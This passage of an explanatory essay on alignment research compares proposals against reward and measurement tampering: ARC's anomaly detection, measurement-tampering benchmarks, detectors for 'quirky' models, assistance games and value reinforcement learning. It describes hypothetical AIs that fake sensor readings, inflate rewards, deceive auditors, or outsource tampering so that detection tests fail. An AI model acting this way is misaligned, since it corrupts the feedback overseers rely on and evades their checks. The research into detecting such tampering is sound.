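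The training cases may include a little undetected tampering, so ARC chooses a small number ε larger than the total share of good pictures with bad causes. Any group of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good pictures could be the complete list of legitimate causes. The detector flags a new case if at least one such group leaves out the case's cause. Here is an invented example with ε = 1%.

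| Why the camera shows a diamond | Share of training set A | Flagged? | Share of training set B | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95.0% | No | 99.5% | No |
| The vault stops a thief | 4.9% | No | 0.4% | Yes |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Yes | 0.1% | Yes |

The detector catches tampering in both cases without a definition of tampering or of a safe diamond. But with training set B, it also flags the vault when it protects the diamond from theft, because thefts were too rare in training. Designers could avoid a hidden-state target by rejecting every flagged plan, but they would lose good solutions that work in new ways.

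To reduce these false alarms, ARC suggests using two sensors, a camera that shows the diamond and a pressure plate that registers its weight. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or the vault stops a thief, both readings are good because the diamond is safe. A robber who fakes both readings also makes them agree, but the diamond's safety is not the cause. The detector could therefore look for the common cause of the two readings in normal cases, which is that the diamond is safe, and accept any plan that produces good readings through that cause. So to allow new solutions, the detector still has to locate the hidden variable, although it does so through the variable's effects and not by name.

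*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, casts doubt on whether anyone can draw this line. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots and the vault's AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. The essay suggests that even a thief with an unfamiliar drill might cause a false alarm.

The essay also describes ARC's idea for telling such cases apart, which relies on partial tampering leaving contradictory evidence. If an AI plans to defend the vault, deleting half of its planned actions may let the thief succeed, in which case every sensor will show that the diamond is gone. If the AI plans to fake two cameras, deleting half of that plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. Designers could therefore delete parts of a plan and check whether the predictor ever forecasts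 that the sensors will disagree.

Running this test on every combination of deletions would take exponentially long. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, so that deleting parts of its plan stops the whole scheme instead of leaving it half-finished. An honest AI can fail the test if a thief is attacking the cameras, because deleting half of its defences leaves some cameras working and others faked. According to the essay, ARC has no solution to this last case.

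*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. One consists of short Python programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a list. Three measurements check the greatest shine and hardness of the items in the list and whether its printed description includes a diamond. A program can fake these, for instance by adding a hard rock or rewriting the code that prints the description. The other datasets cover an AI that may deceive its auditors about its profits, automatic edits to a text, and functions that pass their tests but may be wrong.

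The researchers trained detectors on an easy part of each dataset, where the measurements always match the truth, and a harder part, where they sometimes don't, without showing them the truth for the harder part. The most consistent method trained a simple readout of the model's internal features to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed with each other, then applied it to cases where they were all positive. It separated real successes from fake ones better than simple baselines on three of the four datasets. On the dataset of functions, no method beat the baselines. The cause is uncertain, because that dataset contains no clear traces of failed tampering and the model was also poor at predicting the test results. The researchers also did not train any system to evade the detectors, and that kind of training is what defeated the detector in the apple-collecting task.

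Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tried a much wider range of detectors. They trained two small open models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another. They fitted detectors to easy questions that the models had answered normally, and tested them on hard questions with names from both groups. The best average scores they report were 0.936 for Mistral 7B and 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

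Those scores come from detectors that had also been given the unlabelled test questions. Detectors without those questions did somewhat worse, and they are closer to what designers would need to catch the first dangerous case. For Llama, average scores on every task outside arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Detectors mostly scored higher on an earlier version of the test, probably because it used only one name for each kind of behaviour and they could recognise the name. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked for all the models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

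Work on the theory has also stalled. One of ARC's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it aside. ARC now hopes to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically by analysing its internal structure, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The plan separately requires "something to align to", a function that scores the model's outputs or states of the world. The researcher expects to need decoupled feedback so that an AI makes the world better as the user would eventually judge it, instead of influencing that judgement, but says that ARC has done very little work on this recently.

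### Treating feedback as evidence about the goal

*Assistance games* explicitly include a hidden target. In their best-known form, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine tries to maximise this function and learns about it from the person's behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues show why this weakens the incentive to tamper. Under assumptions similar to those for current-reward-function optimization, the machine's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. Forging praise would not help, because forged praise carries no information about what the person wants. The incentive to gather information can still cause harm, for instance if the machine forces someone to answer its questions.

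To learn from feedback D, the machine applies Bayes' rule to the intended reward function Θ*:

P(Θ* | D) ∝ P(D | Θ*, S, A) × P(Θ*).

The first factor on the right is the *likelihood*, the probability of that feedback if Θ* is what the person wants, given the state S and the machine's action A. To estimate it from data, the machine would need examples that show both the feedback and the true goal. The machine never observes the true goal or the true rewards, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer must specify the likelihood.

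Suppose a robot's user wants either apricots or pears, and the robot assigns each a probability of 50%. It brings an apricot, and the user says "good".

| Designer's assumption about the user | Chance of "good" if the user wants apricots | Chance of "good" if the user wants pears | Robot's belief in apricots after one "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Polite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
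| Contrary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

More feedback does not resolve the ambiguity. After hearing "good" five times, the robot that assumes a sincere user is over 99.99% sure that the user likes apricots, while the robot that assumes a contrary user is equally sure that the user likes pears. A sincere user who likes apricots and a contrary user who likes pears say "good" equally often, so the robot can't tell them apart by counting. The impossibility result for corrupted rewards comes from the same ambiguity.

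Designers often assume that people are approximately rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and rarely make serious mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe feedback the machine has altered. If the machine taped down a "good" button, a likelihood written for sincere users would treat every press as the user's opinion. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify how feedback looks after tampering, which requires a model of the process the machine might corrupt.

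One proposed alternative avoids specifying a likelihood. The machine predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that function. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The machine can observe users updating reward functions, so it can learn from ordinary experience how they do it. But someone has to choose the harmless policy, and the machine may ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined case. The resulting reward function can also be wrong, since people still have to express what they want in it.

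Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward signal itself as evidence about the utility function. Their agent has a prior over utility functions, each of which gives a value to every state, and updates that prior after seeing a reward. They prove that the agent's expected utility after seeing a reward r is exactly r, so with this change alone it makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser.

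In one example, a chess-playing agent considers two utility functions, both of which give 0 to a neutral position. The function u₁, which is correct and has a prior probability of two thirds, gives −1 to a loss, while u₂ gives +1. The agent can choose its evidence to support u₂, the easier goal to satisfy, by losing on purpose and setting its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u₂ is consistent with a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent would become certain of u₂ and value the loss at 1.

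The remedy compares two predictions for each state the agent might reach. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the state's true value, according to the agent's present beliefs about the goal. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action could lead to. With the sensor stuck at 1, the agent is certain to observe a 1 after losing, but it gives only a one-third probability to a loss being worth 1. The rule therefore forbids that action. An honest loss has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

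Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the value of an action reduces to Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over states s and utility functions u. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by inflating it. Designers don't have to list the ways of tampering, but they still need to supply a set of utility functions over states and a prior that matches the agent's reward predictions wherever the sensor works.

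Designers can get such a prior by starting from a few states in which they know the sensor is accurate. In a simulation with 20 states and 10 utility functions, two such states were enough. The theory covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well it works when the two predictions match only approximately, and how the agent should identify what the utility functions refer to in its own model, which is the pointers problem again.

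### The proposals compared

The verdicts in this table apply to tasks whose results people cannot fully check.

| Proposal | What the system optimises | Verdict | Where the hidden state re-enters, or the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents, with or without decoupling | The overseer's rating of each action | Moves it elsewhere | The overseer must foresee the action's hidden effects |
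| MONA | Immediate reward plus the overseer's approval | Moves it elsewhere | The overseer must judge each step, and the agent loses good strategies that nobody can recognise in advance |
| Imitation of humans | Agreement with recorded human actions | Avoids it at a price | The system is limited by what people can demonstrate, and copies their mistakes |
| Anomaly detection that rejects every unusual cause | The original signal, without the flagged plans | Avoids it at a price | It rejects good solutions that work in new ways |
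| Anomaly detection with two sensors | The same | Needs a hidden-state target | The detector must locate the normal shared cause of the readings |
| Assistance games | The person's true reward, as inferred from feedback | Needs a hidden-state target | The designer must supply the likelihood |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function people would have given after a harmless policy | Moves it elsewhere | People must express the right goal in that function |
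| Value reinforcement learning | Expected utility over states | Needs a hidden-state target | The designer must supply utility functions over states and a suitable prior |
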